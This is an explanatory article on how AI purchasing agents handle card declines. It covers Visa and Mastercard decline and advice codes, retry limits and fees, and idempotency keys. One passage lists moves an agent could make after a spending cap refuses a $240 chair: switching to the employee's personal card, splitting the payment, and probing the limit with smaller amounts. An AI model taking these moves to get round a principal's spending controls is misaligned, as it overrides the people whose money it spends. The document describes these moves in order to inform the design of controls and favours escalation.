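# How purchasing agents respond to card declines: retries, workarounds and limit probing

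## How a card payment is refused and what the agent gets to see

A purchasing agent is an AI system that chooses, orders and pays for things on someone's behalf. Its principal is the person or organisation whose money it spends and whose instructions it must follow. Stripe's *AI shopping assistants* describes a typical errand, buying a replacement air purifier filter for under $40, from the same brand if possible, with delivery by Thursday. The agent searches shops, checks the offers against those conditions, asks the buyer to approve one, pays for it and reports back with the order number.

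Until payment standards made for machines are more widespread, Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, agents have to use the payment methods that sellers and consumers already use. For many purchases that means a payment card, and card payments sometimes fail. Stripe, the payments company that published the piece, processes cards for merchants and also runs cards for businesses that give them to employees, customers or agents. Its technical documents therefore describe the same refusal from both sides.

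Suppose an employee asks an agent to buy a $240 office chair. The company has given the agent a card that allows at most $200 per payment. The agent's browser also holds the employee's personal card. The agent enters the company card at checkout and submits the payment.

### From the checkout to the issuer

Pressing the pay button starts an authorization, which consists of a request to approve the payment and the response to it. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or processor that submits its card payments to the card network. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, routes the request to the issuer, the bank or card company that issued the card. The issuer approves or refuses the payment, and its response returns to the shop by the same route.

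No money moves at this point. If the issuer approves the payment, it sets the amount aside, and the shop collects it later, usually within a day or two. If the issuer refuses, it sends back a decline with a code that may or may not give the reason.

The agent, the shop and the issuer each have only some of the information about a purchase. The agent has the employee's instruction and whatever it was told about the card, which may not include the limit. The shop has the basket and the delivery address but can't see the card's rules. The issuer has the rules but very little information about the purchase. The sample authorization request in Stripe's *Issuing for agents* includes an amount, the seller's name, a category code for the type of business, a city and a country, but not the goods. The company can attach its own notes to the card in advance, such as an order number or the one merchant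 it expects the agent to use, and these then accompany every request. Without them, the issuer of the company card sees $240 going to a furniture shop but can't tell whether the payment is for a chair or a lamp.

Every party after the agent can stop the payment: the shop, its processor, the card network and, last, the issuer. A shop can keep a block list or refuse a certain kind of card. Its processor can block a payment that looks risky. The network can also block a payment. Checkout.com's *Issuing decline codes* (2025), a list for businesses that issue cards through that company, includes the case where the network blocked a transaction and may suspect fraud.

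### Spending controls

The $200 cap on the company card is a spending control, a rule that makes the card's issuer refuse any payment that breaks it. Controls can limit the amount, the period or the kind of seller. Stripe's documentation for agent cards shows one card with two caps, $1,000 a month and $100 per payment, and another that a travel agent can use only with airlines and hotels.

When a card has a monthly cap, the issuer counts what the agent has already spent that month, including approved payments that the sellers haven't yet collected, so a $240 chair may pass on the 3rd and fail on the 28th. If the cap is per payment, the issuer checks only the amount of that payment, and a chair that exceeds the cap fails on any day. Not every provider offers both. Mercury's *Agent cards*, which describes a business card made for AI agents, mentions only daily, weekly and monthly limits. Mercury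 lets the agent fetch the card number, expiry date and security code without a person's help, but only a human can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it.

Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* sets out the order in which an issuing platform works through a request:

1. Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the spending controls allow the payment. If any of these fails, it declines at once.
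2. If the company has set up software to decide on payments in real time, Stripe asks that software, which has two seconds to answer. If the company has none, Stripe approves.
3. Stripe records the outcome and notifies the company.

The payment for the chair fails at the first step, so the company's own software can't make an exception. The company still receives the notification afterwards.

The company can apply a control to one card, or to all of one cardholder's cards on the same platform. The control does not cover the employee's personal card, which has its own issuer and limits.

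### Three sources of refusal

In the chair's case the issuer received the request and turned it down, which is called an issuer decline. The cause may be a spending control, but it may equally be an empty account, an expired card, a wrong security code or suspected fraud. Automated systems make the decision using signals such as the cardholder's habits and the balance.

A fraud filter on the merchant's side can block a payment that the issuer would approve or has already approved. Stripe's filter, Radar, scores each payment and blocks the riskiest, such as those where the security code or postal code doesn't match. Stripe's *Declines* is inconsistent about whether a blocked payment reaches the issuer. The text says that Stripe first gets the issuer's authorization and then doesn't charge the card, so the buyer may see a pending amount on the statement for a few days. But the sample record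 of a blocked payment has the status "not_sent_to_network". If the request never reached the issuer, the issuer has no record that could help explain what went wrong. Stripe tells cardholders to ask the business about payments stopped that early.

In a technical failure, by contrast, nobody has decided to refuse the payment. The network may be unable to route the request, the issuer's systems may be down, or the connection may time out. The card networks have codes for such cases, and Stripe's *A complete list of card decline codes* includes "Issuer or switch unavailable" and "System error". The processor can also reject a mistyped card number as invalid before sending the request on. If a timeout happens because the issuer's answer got lost on its way back, the issuer may have approved the payment while the shop and the agent are still waiting, and a second attempt could then charge the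 buyer twice.

A technical failure can lead to a decline. If a company's approval software doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a preset choice. If Stripe doesn't answer the card network in time, the network can decide for it, following instructions set in advance. A decline caused by such a delay can look to the shop like any other, although no one assessed the purchase.

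### What goes missing on the way back

The issuer's side records exactly why the payment for the chair failed. Stripe logs the outcome as "spending_controls", which the company can see in its dashboard. Checkout.com's list is more detailed, and a card's owner can learn whether the payment went to a blocked category of merchant, went to a specific blocked merchant, or exceeded the card's velocity limit (a cap on spending). In each case the listed remedy is to update the controls, which the card's owner can do but the shop can't.

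The shop receives much less information. According to Stripe's *Card declines*, a declined payment comes back with up to two codes of two to four digits, one for the refusal and one with advice on what to do next. What each code means depends on the network. Issuers put most declines into a generic category that leaves the exact reason unclear, and for privacy and security they discuss the specifics only with the cardholder. A shop that wants to know why a card failed therefore has to send the customer to the bank.

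The shop may then withhold some of the information it received. Stripe tells merchants to present a refusal for suspected fraud, or for a card reported lost or stolen, as a generic decline. This sensibly keeps someone with a stolen card from learning at checkout that the owner has reported it, but an honest buyer sees the same uninformative message. Stripe's own generic code also covers both refusals by the issuer for an unknown reason and blocks by Radar, so information about who refused the payment can be lost before the message reaches the checkout page.

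At an ordinary web checkout, the agent sees only a sentence about the decline. WooCommerce's *Understanding Failed Payments*, a help page for shops that use its software, lists the messages a customer may see. Some give the reason, such as an expired card. Others say little more than "Your card was declined", or report a problem with the payment and add "Please try again or use a different payment method." That advice was written for a human shopper, who knows whose cards are in the wallet. An agent working in an employee's browser reads the same advice and can switch to the employee's personal card with one click.

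The company can look up why a payment was refused, but the agent cannot unless someone has given it access to that information. If the company's finance team manages the card, the employee may not be able to see the reason either.

Web checkouts will not disappear soon. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, note that when one large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside its chat window in March 2026, it sent buyers back to the merchants' own checkouts. They also tested whether shops admit automated visitors that identify themselves as such. At 105 of 555 merchant sites (18.9%), neither of their two visitors could read even the home page. An agent blocked this way has not had a payment refused, because it never offered one, but the result may look much the same to the employee waiting for a chair.

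### Agents that pay through an interface

Stripe's documentation for agent cards distinguishes browser checkout, where the agent types card details into a form made for people, from programmatic checkout, where software on both sides exchanges structured messages. In programmatic checkout, the agent may hand over a shared payment token instead of a card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes the token as a reference to a stored payment method, with usage limits and an expiry, that never reveals the card number.

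Structured messages can distinguish the sources of refusal. Google publishes error codes for shops that sell through it using the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkout between shops and the platforms that agents run on. "payment_declined" means that the issuer or bank refused, "payment_failed" means that a technical problem kept the bank from reaching a decision, and "rejected_for_fraud" means that the order itself looked fraudulent. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* also has merchants test a "payment_declined" error by simulating a refusal by the issuer before they go live. If an agent buying the chair receives this code, it can at least rule out a broken connection.

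The agent still can't tell that a $200 cap caused the refusal. Google defines "payment_declined" to cover insufficient funds, suspected fraud and problems with the card. The accompanying sample message marks the error "recoverable" and suggests trying a different payment method or contacting the bank. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* specification defines a "recoverable" error as one the platform can resolve by changing its inputs, and directs the platform to update them and retry. The same specification normally requires the buyer to review and place the order personally on a trusted screen, except at shops that support signed mandates. Where that rule applies, a person is likely to be present when the refusal arrives.

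Other interfaces return more information. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* documents a wallet, Link, in which the agent requests permission to spend a stated amount and receives a one-time credential only after the customer approves. Before making a request, the agent can look up the wallet's limits per payment, per day and per thirty days, and how much remains under each. If the payment fails, it can read the issuer's decline code, where there is one. If a payment method has been refused, the agent is supposed to ask the customer to pick another. If a charge exceeds the approved amount, the agent gets a separate notice of this and must file a new request for the correct amount, which the customer must also approve.

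If the employee had approved $200 through such a wallet and the chair had come to $240, the agent would have learned exactly what was wrong, because the wallet's operator sets the limit and writes the message. But when a separate issuer enforces the cap, as with the company card, and sends back a generic code, the agent receives only that code with a label.

### The chair, after the refusal

The agent is still at the furniture shop's web checkout. The chair is in the basket, the page reads "Your card was declined", and the employee is doing something else. Several moves are open to it:

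- It could submit the same payment again, with the same card and amount. This is a retry, and the issuer would receive a second request for $240.
- It could switch to the employee's personal card. The request would then go to a different issuer, which has no $200 rule from the company to apply. A further attempt that changes the card, amount, seller or route to get the refused result is a workaround.
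- It could pay $120 twice, if the shop accepts part payments. Dividing a purchase so that each piece falls under a limit is splitting.
- It could try other amounts, say $220, then $210, then $199, by changing what is in the basket. Making attempts in order to learn from the answers where a limit lies is limit probing.
- It could look for a chair that costs less than $200.
- It could stop, tell the employee that the company card was refused for a $240 chair, and ask what to do. Handing the decision back to the principal in this way is escalation.

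## What decline codes say, and what they leave out

If the agent at the furniture shop can read the code behind the message "Your card was declined", how much it learns depends partly on the network, because Visa and Mastercard sort refusals differently. Both networks wrote their codes for merchants, who have to decide whether trying the card again is worthwhile.

### Visa's four categories

An issuer that refuses a Visa payment must send the code that most accurately reflects the reason. Visa (2024) imposes this duty in the edition of its public rulebook dated 13 April 2024, which sorts the codes into four categories:

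| Category | Example codes | What the merchant may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Issuer will never approve | 14 invalid account number; 41 lost card; 43 stolen card; 46 closed account; 57 transaction not permitted to cardholder | Never resubmit the same payment credential |
| 2. Issuer cannot approve at this time | 51 insufficient funds; 59 suspected fraud; 61 amount over the limit; 65 too many withdrawals; 91 issuer or switch inoperative | Try again, within a cap on attempts |
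| 3. Issuer cannot approve with these details | 54 expired card; 55 incorrect PIN; N7 wrong security code | Check the details and try again, within the same cap |
| 4. Generic codes | All others, including 05 "do not honor" | Try again, within the same cap |

The word "never" in category 1 applies only to the payment credential, which is a card number or a token that stands in for one. Most category 1 codes describe a card that has stopped working or never existed. The acquirer Elavon (2021) explains that the category also covers some valid accounts, when a permanent restriction on the product or a regulation rules out the transaction. Code 57 fits that description. Once an issuer has sent a category 1 code, it must keep sending the same one.

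Category 2 is the most mixed. It covers empty accounts, system outages, suspected fraud and amounts over a limit, because in each case the issuer's answer might change. Visa's *New Rules and Fees to Enhance Ecosystem Risk Performance* (2019), the bulletin that announced the categories, describes an issuer that is prepared to approve and "would welcome a further authorization attempt in the future". This describes an account that is short of money until payday fairly well, but it fits the company card with its $200 cap poorly, because the issuer will refuse $240 next week as well.

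Visa has moved decline codes between categories several times, so any list of them needs a date. Code 14, for a card number that doesn't exist, started in category 3, which covers details to correct. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) placed it in both category 1 and category 3 from April 2021 and told merchants never to reuse the number. Since 13 April 2024 it has been only in category 1, although a guide from the payments company Adyen still lists it in both. An agent that has mistyped a digit can still correct it, because the corrected number is a different credential.

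In 2021, Visa moved four other codes in the opposite direction, from "never" to "not at this time". It said the codes could describe temporary conditions, and that a ban on further attempts could lose the issuer a sale or send the customer to a competitor's card. One of the four is code 93, for a payment that would violate the law, so a shop may try again after a refusal on legal grounds. That makes sense only if the categories reflect the chance of a later approval.

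### Mastercard's groups and advice codes

Mastercard puts many refusals into groups and can add a merchant advice code, which tells the merchant whether and when to try again. Qualpay's *MasterCard's Decline Code Grouping and MAC* (2021), a processor's notice from the time the system started, lists three groups:

- **79, lifecycle:** an invalid card number (14) or an expired card (54).
- **82, policy:** an invalid merchant (03) or amount (13), a transaction not permitted (57), a restricted card (62), or withdrawals over the permitted amount (61) or number (65).
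- **83, security:** a lost or stolen card (41, 43), an invalid PIN (55) or a security violation (63).

Mastercard's group code replaces the issuer's own decline code. In an example from the Brazilian acquirer Cielo, the issuer declines an expired card with code 54, and Mastercard changes this to 79 and adds an advice code. The shop loses little information in that case, but with code 82 it can't tell whether the card has a $200 cap, is barred from furniture shops or doesn't work in that country.

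TabaPay's *Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC)*, a payments company's more recent guide, lists only codes 57 and 62 under policy. An amount limit may therefore still reach some shops as 61. The main advice codes in that guide are these:

| Advice code | Meaning | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | New account information available | An expired, replaced or upgraded card |
| 02 | Cannot approve at this time, try again later | Lack of funds, or a balance over the credit limit |
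| 03 | Do not try again | A closed account or fraud |
| 21 | Payment cancellation | The cardholder has cancelled a recurring agreement |
| 24 to 30 | Retry after 1 hour, 24 hours, or 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 days | Lack of funds for a recurring payment |

The codes that give a waiting time before a retry are the most precise, but they are meant for subscriptions. TabaPay pairs them with code 51 (insufficient funds) on recurring payments, so a one-time purchase, such as a chair, should not produce one.

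The advice sent with a policy refusal can mislead an agent, because it depends on whether newer card details exist. According to TabaPay, code 82 with advice 03 means that a search found no updated credentials. If newer details may exist, the merchant receives advice 01, and Qualpay tells it to check Account Updater, a service that supplies replacement card details. If the company card's cap produced code 82, an agent could wrongly read 03 as a firm prohibition from the company, or 01 as an invitation to find the new card number. A replacement card could well have the same cap.

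Other advice codes describe the type of card. PayPal's *Merchant Advice Codes* includes 41 for a consumer's single-use virtual card number and 43 for a multi-use one. TabaPay explains that a merchant with code 41 can ask the customer to add another payment source for ongoing purchases. That suits a shopper who has forgotten which card they used. But a principal may have given an agent a single-use number so that it could pay only once, and an agent that follows the merchant's suggestion would bypass that limit.

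An agent also has to know which numbering system a code belongs to. Code 05 is the generic refusal in Visa's list, but as a Mastercard advice code it means "Negotiated value not approved". Code 83 will soon differ between the networks too. Mastercard uses it for a broad group of security reasons, including a wrong PIN, while Visa is introducing it for fraud blocks by its own network.

### Why so many refusals are generic

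In a review before the 2019 bulletin, Visa found that many issuers used a single code for all declines, or codes that gave very little information. Merchants couldn't tell insufficient funds from a blocked card, so they kept retrying both.

Stripe's account of generic declines suggests that issuers send generic codes partly to protect privacy and prevent fraud. Visa's rules may have given issuers another reason to send 05, which doesn't commit them to refusing the credential permanently, as a category 1 code does. Visa threatened enforcement against issuers that approved a payment after sending a category 1 code. In other cases, issuers lacked the right code. Visa acknowledged in 2020 that they had no suitable code outside category 1 for several temporary conditions.

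Some generic codes came from Visa itself. Until October 2025, Visa returned the generic code 05 when somebody tried to pay with a suspended or deactivated commercial virtual card. It then switched to 78, according to *Updates to Visa response codes* (2025), a notice to merchants from the processor Checkout.com. Companies often generate virtual card numbers from one main account, and an agent's card may be one of them.

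Even for the more specific code, the lists differ on what a merchant should do. TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates* puts 78 in category 1, while PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* puts it in category 2, as Visa's 2024 rulebook does. If a company freezes its agent's card, a shop following TabaPay's list must never retry the card, while a shop following PayPal's may try again later.

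Visa discourages generic codes mainly by charging issuers that overuse them. The Visa bulletin limited these codes to 5% of an issuer's declines and announced a fee for each one above that share, payable in Latin America and the Caribbean from April 2021. The fee was $0.10 for domestic declines, where the issuer and merchant were in the same country, and $0.25 for cross-border ones. An issuer with 100,000 domestic declines, 30,000 of them generic, would exceed the limit by 25,000 and owe $2,500.

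A fee on vague codes gives issuers a reason to send specific ones, even when they are wrong. Visa forbids processors to alter an issuer's code, but it now replaces some codes itself. In October 2025 it began changing code 57 to 05, according to Checkout.com's *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026). Since 25 April 2026, TabaPay reports, the codes Visa reclassifies have counted towards the issuer's generic total, on which the fee depends, so an issuer gains nothing by giving a vague refusal a specific code. However, the shop receives 05 instead of 57 and cannot tell whether the original code was accurate.

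TabaPay says that on 25 October 2026 Visa will reserve codes 57 and 83 for its own use, so issuers will no longer be able to send them. Code 83 is for fraud blocks by Visa's network. *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of upcoming network changes from the card-issuing platform Marqeta, confirms that issuers and acquirers worldwide must support a new code for fraud declines from the October release.

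Visa has also assigned more informative codes to particular cases. When an issuer deletes a token because of fraud, a lost card or a closed account, no further attempt with that token can succeed. Issuers used to answer such attempts with code 05, but Yemi-Olatunji (2026), in *Visa response code reclassification*, reports that Visa has repurposed code 46, "closed account", for them. Agents that pay with tokens can now stop at the first code 46.

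It is hard to tell how well the pressure has worked. Adyen says code 05 is the most frequent refusal reason, but its guide still lists code 14 in its old place, so that statement may predate the changes of the past two years.

### Whether the card works and whether the principal agrees

A merchant uses these codes to decide whether it can charge a card again. The agent also needs to know whether its principal permits the purchase, and for a one-off payment the codes rarely help it find out.

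A decline code can indicate whether a shop may charge a card again, but not whether the company would approve the purchase. If the company card had been reported lost, the issuer would send code 41, and no shop could ever charge that card again. The employee would still want the chair, and the company might gladly pay for it with a replacement card. If the chair exceeds the cap, the shop may be free to try again later, even though the company has decided that its agent should not make payments of that size and may have no intention of changing that decision.

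#### Amount and count limits

Visa's table of codes doesn't mention controls that a company sets on its own cards, so an issuer has to choose the closest code. Code 61, which the 2024 rulebook labels "Exceeds approval amount limit", is probably the closest for an amount limit. Code 65 is probably the closest for a limit on the number of payments, such as three a day, although its label still refers to withdrawals. Both codes belong to category 2, for which Checkout.com's *Visa response codes* (2025) gives merchants a single recommendation, "Try again later."

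This advice is useless for the chair, because waiting doesn't change a per-payment cap. With a monthly cap it would be technically correct, but the company might not want the agent to follow it. The agent would see code 61 whether the company regarded the cap as a budget and was content for the agent to wait, or expected the agent to ask before spending most of next month's allowance on a chair.

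Code 61 also doesn't show who set the limit. A bank may impose a daily maximum to contain the damage from a stolen card, and the principal, who may never have heard of it, may be annoyed that the payment failed. The company's $200 cap could produce the same code, in which case the control has worked as intended.

#### Barred types of merchant

Suppose instead that the company has barred furniture shops. The closest match is code 57, "transaction not permitted to cardholder", which is in category 1 in the 2024 rulebook. Until October 2025, the shop would have received a code that barred it from retrying. Since then, Visa may have converted the issuer's 57 into 05, a category 4 code, which allows the shop to retry even though the company's rule hasn't changed. If the company card were a Mastercard, the decline could arrive as code 82, in the same group as a restricted card.

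Visa added another code for blocks, 5C, in April 2025. Cielo's *New retry codes for Visa* explains that 5C covers refusals under an issuer's rules for a whole range of cards. It is therefore a better fit when a bank bars one of its card products from a certain type of shop than when a company restricts one employee's agent. Checkout.com again recommends trying later.

#### The code for a cardholder's own block

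Visa introduced 9G at the same time. Of Visa's codes for one-off payments, it comes closest to a refusal by the principal. Visa returns it when the cardholder has blocked the transaction through card controls, such as those in a banking app, and Cielo defines it as "blocked by the cardholder - contact the cardholder". Yet 9G too belongs to category 2, so *Visa response codes* lists it under "Try again later", together with outages and empty accounts.

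The classification is reasonable for a merchant, because a cardholder can lift a block in an app within seconds and the next attempt may then succeed. An agent should give more weight to the label than to the category, because if it treats the block as temporary and keeps trying, it is waiting for its principal to give in.

Agents may not see this code often. Galileo's *Card Network Mandates*, written for businesses that issue cards through Galileo, tells them not to expect 9G, though other issuers may behave differently. On a company card, the cardholder may be the employee, while the finance team sets the controls. A shop that receives 9G and contacts the employee might then be asking someone who didn't set the block and can't lift it.

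#### Subscriptions, where a refusal is final

For recurring payments, the networks have codes that show the payer has firmly refused. TabaPay lists R0 for an order to stop one payment, R1 for an order to stop all future payments to a merchant or type of merchant, and R3 for an order that covers all merchants. All three are in category 1, so the merchant must not try again. Mastercard's advice code 21 similarly shows that a cardholder has cancelled a recurring agreement.

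These codes protect customers from merchants that keep charging them. Merchants start subscription payments, so the network needs a way to pass on the customer's objection. With a purchasing agent, the unwanted attempt would come from the customer's own side. Neither network's list has an equally firm code for a customer who wants to stop the agent from making a particular purchase.

#### When the card's rules are the whole policy

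A company could avoid much of this difficulty by letting the agent buy anything the card will pay for, with its spending controls as the whole policy. Few companies are likely to mean this literally, since the issuer can't check what the agent is buying. Even then, the agent would have to interpret declines, because code 61 might come from the company's own cap or from a bank limit that the company would have been happy to see lifted.

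### Refusals by ground

The table below sorts declines by their underlying reason, regardless of how a network categorizes them. A generic 05 code could stand for almost any of these reasons.

| Ground | Codes that may appear | What the code reveals | What the agent must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Visa 91, 96 | A system failed; nobody has necessarily assessed the purchase | Whether the first attempt went through after all |
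| Wrong details | Visa 14, 54, 55, N7; Mastercard 79, or 83 for a wrong PIN | Some of the card data is wrong or out of date | The correct details, and whether the agent may use a replacement card |
| Lack of funds | 51 on either network; Mastercard advice 02 or 24 to 30 | The account or credit line can't cover the amount now | When money will be available, and whether the principal wants to spend it on this |
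| Limit | Visa 61, 65; Mastercard 82 or the original code | The amount or number of payments is too high; 82 alone doesn't show even this | The figure and period, who set the limit, and whether that person would make an exception |
| Prohibition | Visa 57, 5C, 9G, or R0, R1 and R3 for subscriptions; Mastercard 82 or advice 21 | A rule or order bars the payment; only 9G, the R codes and advice 21 point to the cardholder | Exactly what the rule bars, who made it, and whether it applies to the purchase or only to this card |
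| Suspected fraud | Visa 59, and 83 from October 2026; Mastercard 83 | The issuer or network distrusts the payment or the card | Whether the principal recognises the attempt, and whether the card is still safe to use |

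## When trying again is legitimate, and what the networks charge for

Whether to retry a payment with the same card, seller and amount depends on how the last attempt ended. If the connection broke before an answer arrived, the payment may already have gone through, and a careless retry could charge the buyer twice. If the issuer refused for a reason that may pass, such as an outage, a later retry can succeed. If the owner has reported the card stolen, retries will fail, and the card networks may charge a fee for them.

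### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose the employee has settled for a $180 chair, which the company card's $200 cap allows. The agent submits the payment and the issuer approves it, but the connection drops before the confirmation page loads. The agent can't tell whether the order went through.

If the agent pays again, the issuer will probably approve the second payment too. Each payment is below $200, so the per-payment cap doesn't prevent the mistake, and the issuer would then have set aside $360 for one chair.

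An idempotency key prevents this. It is an identifier, usually a long random string, that software sends with a payment request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. For the chair it would work as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a key for this purchase, saves it and sends it with the request to pay $180.
2. The shop's payment system has no record of the key, so it stores the key and asks the issuer for authorization. The issuer approves, and the system stores that result with the key.
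3. The connection fails, and the agent receives nothing.
4. The agent sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The system finds the key in its records. It returns the stored approval and doesn't contact the issuer again.

If the original request never reached the shop, the system has no record of its key and processes the repeat as a new payment. The agent can therefore resend the request without knowing whether the first one arrived. A well-built system also rejects a repeated key if the amount has changed, and if the original payment is still in progress, it reports that instead of starting another.

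All this depends on the agent's software reusing the same key. If it restarts after a crash and generates a new key, the shop's system will treat the request as an order for a second chair. The software should save the key before the first attempt, outside anything the agent might lose or rewrite.

The same mechanism can block a new attempt after a decline. Some systems store refusals as well as approvals, and they return the old refusal whenever the old key arrives, even if the company has since raised the cap. In these systems, a new attempt needs a new key. It also reaches the card network as a new request, so it counts towards the limits described below, whereas a repeat answered from the shop's records does not.

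At an ordinary web checkout, the agent usually can't attach a key, because it is filling in a form. The shop's site may create one itself, but reloading the page or refilling the basket may produce a new one. Before submitting the form again, the agent should look for the order in the shop's order history or the employee's inbox, or ask someone who can see the card's pending payments.

Visa's 2024 rulebook gives an issuer ten seconds to answer a point-of-sale request, or five in Europe, after which Visa answers on the issuer's behalf. Outside Europe, a merchant or acquirer must wait at least 15 seconds before treating the request as timed out. If an approval arrives after that, the merchant must send a reversal to cancel the approval.

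The reversal helps only when the shop stopped waiting for the approval. If the connection broke between the agent and the shop, the shop received the approval on time and considers the chair sold, so it sends no reversal. The cardholder can dispute a second charge, and Visa's dispute rules include a condition for duplicate processing, but checking for an order confirmation before retrying is much quicker.

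### After a temporary refusal

Visa lets a merchant retry a declined payment up to 20 times in 30 days unless the decline code is in the "never approve" category. Visa has changed the limit twice, so many pages still list it as 15.

Visa's original limit was four attempts in 16 days. According to its 2019 bulletin, merchants went far beyond this, which raised costs and lowered approval rates. Visa raised the limit to 15 attempts in 30 days from 18 April 2020. It also announced fees for exceeding the new limit in Latin America and the Caribbean, starting in April 2021.

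Visa's retry limit rose to 20 on 25 May 2025. PayPal's *April 2025 Release Guide* (2025) describes the change as global and says it was made because more approvals were coming after the 15th retry. Cielo's *New limit for Visa retries starting May 25, 2025* confirms the date for merchants in Brazil, and TabaPay's current list of Visa codes also gives the limit as 20.

The sources that give a limit of 15 are therefore out of date, at least in part. Visa's April 2024 rulebook was correct when it came out. PayPal's guide to retry penalties uses the older limit in its tables and the newer one in its fee section. Stripe's *Payment blocked due to excessive retries* still describes a limit of 15, and for some merchants Stripe blocks further attempts at that point if it thinks they are unlikely to succeed. A shop may therefore reach its processor's limit before Visa's.

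Visa charges for the 21st retry and each one after it. The fee is $0.10 if the issuer and merchant are in the same country and $0.25 if they are not. PayPal lists the same amounts for the United States, Canada, Europe, Latin America, Japan and Australia. TabaPay's *Visa's Revised System Integrity Fees for Noncompliant International Authorization Reattempts* (2025) gives 25 April 2026 as the date the cross-border fee rose from $0.15 in the United States and Canada. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) gives the same date for higher cross-border fees in Europe and in Visa's region for Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

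#### How long to wait

Visa limits the number of attempts but doesn't require any interval between them. An agent could make all 20 retries in 20 minutes without being charged a fee, although few temporary problems clear up that quickly.

How long to wait before retrying depends on why the card was declined. An outage may end within minutes, but an empty account stays empty until someone deposits money. After Mastercard's advice code 02 (try again later), PayPal suggests waiting 72 hours. At that pace a merchant makes at most ten retries in 30 days, half the number Visa allows. If the security code was wrong, waiting doesn't help, and the agent should check the code before trying again.

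For the $240 chair, all 20 retries would fail, however far apart they were. Visa chose that number with merchants in mind, and an agent shouldn't treat it as a guide to how often to retry.

#### What Visa counts as the same payment

PayPal says Visa identifies a retry by the acquirer, the merchant's identifier, the card number or token, and the amount, among other data. This method is close to the definition of a retry used here, and there are several ways it can give one card more than one retry count.

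Visa counts attempts on a token separately from attempts on the card number behind it, so it doesn't charge a shop for trying the full card number after the token is declined. Since May 2025 Visa has also kept separate counts for payments started by the cardholder and by the merchant, as Checkout.com confirms in *Changes to Visa system integrity fees*. When an agent presses the pay button, the payment presumably counts as started by the cardholder, while a subscription renewal is started by the merchant.

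Changing the amount may also start a new count. If the agent removes a cushion from the basket and the total falls from $260 to $240, Visa would probably count the two attempts as different payments.

Visa complained in a 2019 bulletin that some merchants and acquirers were changing the data after a decline to find a gap in the issuer's controls. It therefore required the merchant's country, its category code and the technical description of the sale to stay the same on a retry, and allowed only the amount to change. For example, if a company has barred its card from furniture shops, a furniture shop can't switch to a bookshop's category code and try again.

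Visa announced that from April 2021 it would charge the same $0.10 and $0.25 for such changes in Latin America and the Caribbean. Elavon's *Visa system integrity programme update*, a March 2021 notice to European merchants, described the same ban but said its start date had not yet been set.

### After a final refusal

Visa allows no retries with the same card number or token after a "never approve" code, and it charges the same fees of $0.10 and $0.25 for even the first one. According to Elavon's notice, the ban began in October 2021. For the six months before that, retries after these codes counted towards the general limit of 15.

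Some refusals that an issuer marks as final reach the shop under a code that allows retries. PayPal reports that in April 2025 Visa began converting codes 12 (invalid transaction) and 15 (no such issuer) to the generic code 05 for online payments. The shop may then retry up to 20 times without a fee, although the issuer has said it will never approve the payment. Visa currently treats code 57 the same way, but from 25 October 2026 a shop that receives it should never retry and will pay a fee if it does, according to *Changes to Visa response codes*.

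Mastercard forbids merchants from retrying a transaction with the same card number and expiry date after certain decline codes. PayPal lists these codes as 04, 14, 15, 41, 43 and 54, which include lost, stolen and expired cards. Mastercard charges no per-attempt fee for breaking this rule, but it can investigate merchants that do so persistently. For expired cards, Visa allows 20 retries with the old date, while Mastercard allows none.

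In June 2025 Mastercard added two codes that help tell a final refusal from a temporary one. Code 46 means the account is closed, and code 72 means it is not yet active. If a company creates a card for its agent but forgets to activate it, code 72 would show that somebody can fix the problem.

#### The fee tied to advice codes

Mastercard does charge for retries after two of its merchant advice codes, 03 (do not try again) and 21 (payment cancellation).

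The fee applies when an online payment is declined with either code and the same card has already had such a decline at the same merchant within the past 30 days. A single decline never triggers it, and neither does a retry that the issuer approves. PayPal lists the fee as $0.03 in the United States and Canada, €0.50 in Europe, and $0.50 in Latin America, Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and Africa.

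Until recently the two payments also had to be for the same amount, which made the fee easy to avoid. A shop could follow a refused payment of $240 with one for $239.99, and Mastercard would not charge the fee. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* says that some systems changed the amount and avoided the fee, and calls this a loophole. Mastercard removed the condition in Europe on 1 May 2025 and in the United States and Canada on 1 January 2026. An agent that tries $240, $220 and $210 at one shop, and receives advice code 03 each time, now costs that shop two fees instead of none.

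TabaPay tells merchants to avoid any further transaction with that card for 30 days, even for a different amount. This makes sense when the account is closed but could cause problems with a spending control, because code 03 can also accompany a policy refusal. If the company card were a Mastercard and the $240 chair produced that combination, the employee might reasonably tell the agent to buy the $180 chair instead. The issuer would approve the payment and Mastercard would charge no retry fee, but a shop that followed TabaPay's instruction literally would refuse the card for 30 days.

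### Mastercard's limit on repeated declines

Mastercard also charges for large numbers of declined attempts, whatever the advice code. Paya, a payment processor, says the fee used to start after 20 declines on the same card at the same merchant within 24 hours. On 1 October 2022 Mastercard lowered the threshold to ten. Evolved's *Mastercard Transaction Processing Excellence Program* still lists 20, but PayPal's guide also gives ten and adds a monthly threshold of 35 retries in 30 days.

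Each attempt over the threshold costs $0.50 in the United States, Canada and Australia and €0.55 in Europe. That is five times Visa's domestic fee, so the total depends heavily on the card's network.

It is less clear whether changing the amount avoids this fee. PayPal says that Mastercard counts attempts for the same amount, while Paya mentions only the card and the merchant. If PayPal is right, an agent could stay under the threshold by lowering the total a little each time, a loophole that Mastercard has closed for its advice codes. To be safe, a shop should count every decline on a card, whatever the amount.

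Paya also says Mastercard recommends that acquirers stop sending requests after ten declines in 24 hours and use a separate type of request, the account status inquiry, to check whether a card works. An agent that only needs to check whether its card is active has no good reason to attempt a purchase.

In the United States, Mastercard charges a $0.02 advice-code fee when a decline in one of its three groups (lifecycle, policy or security) comes with advice code 01 or 03. The fee applies from the first decline, so a shop can be charged for a refusal even if nobody tries again, though the amount is too small to matter for a single purchase.

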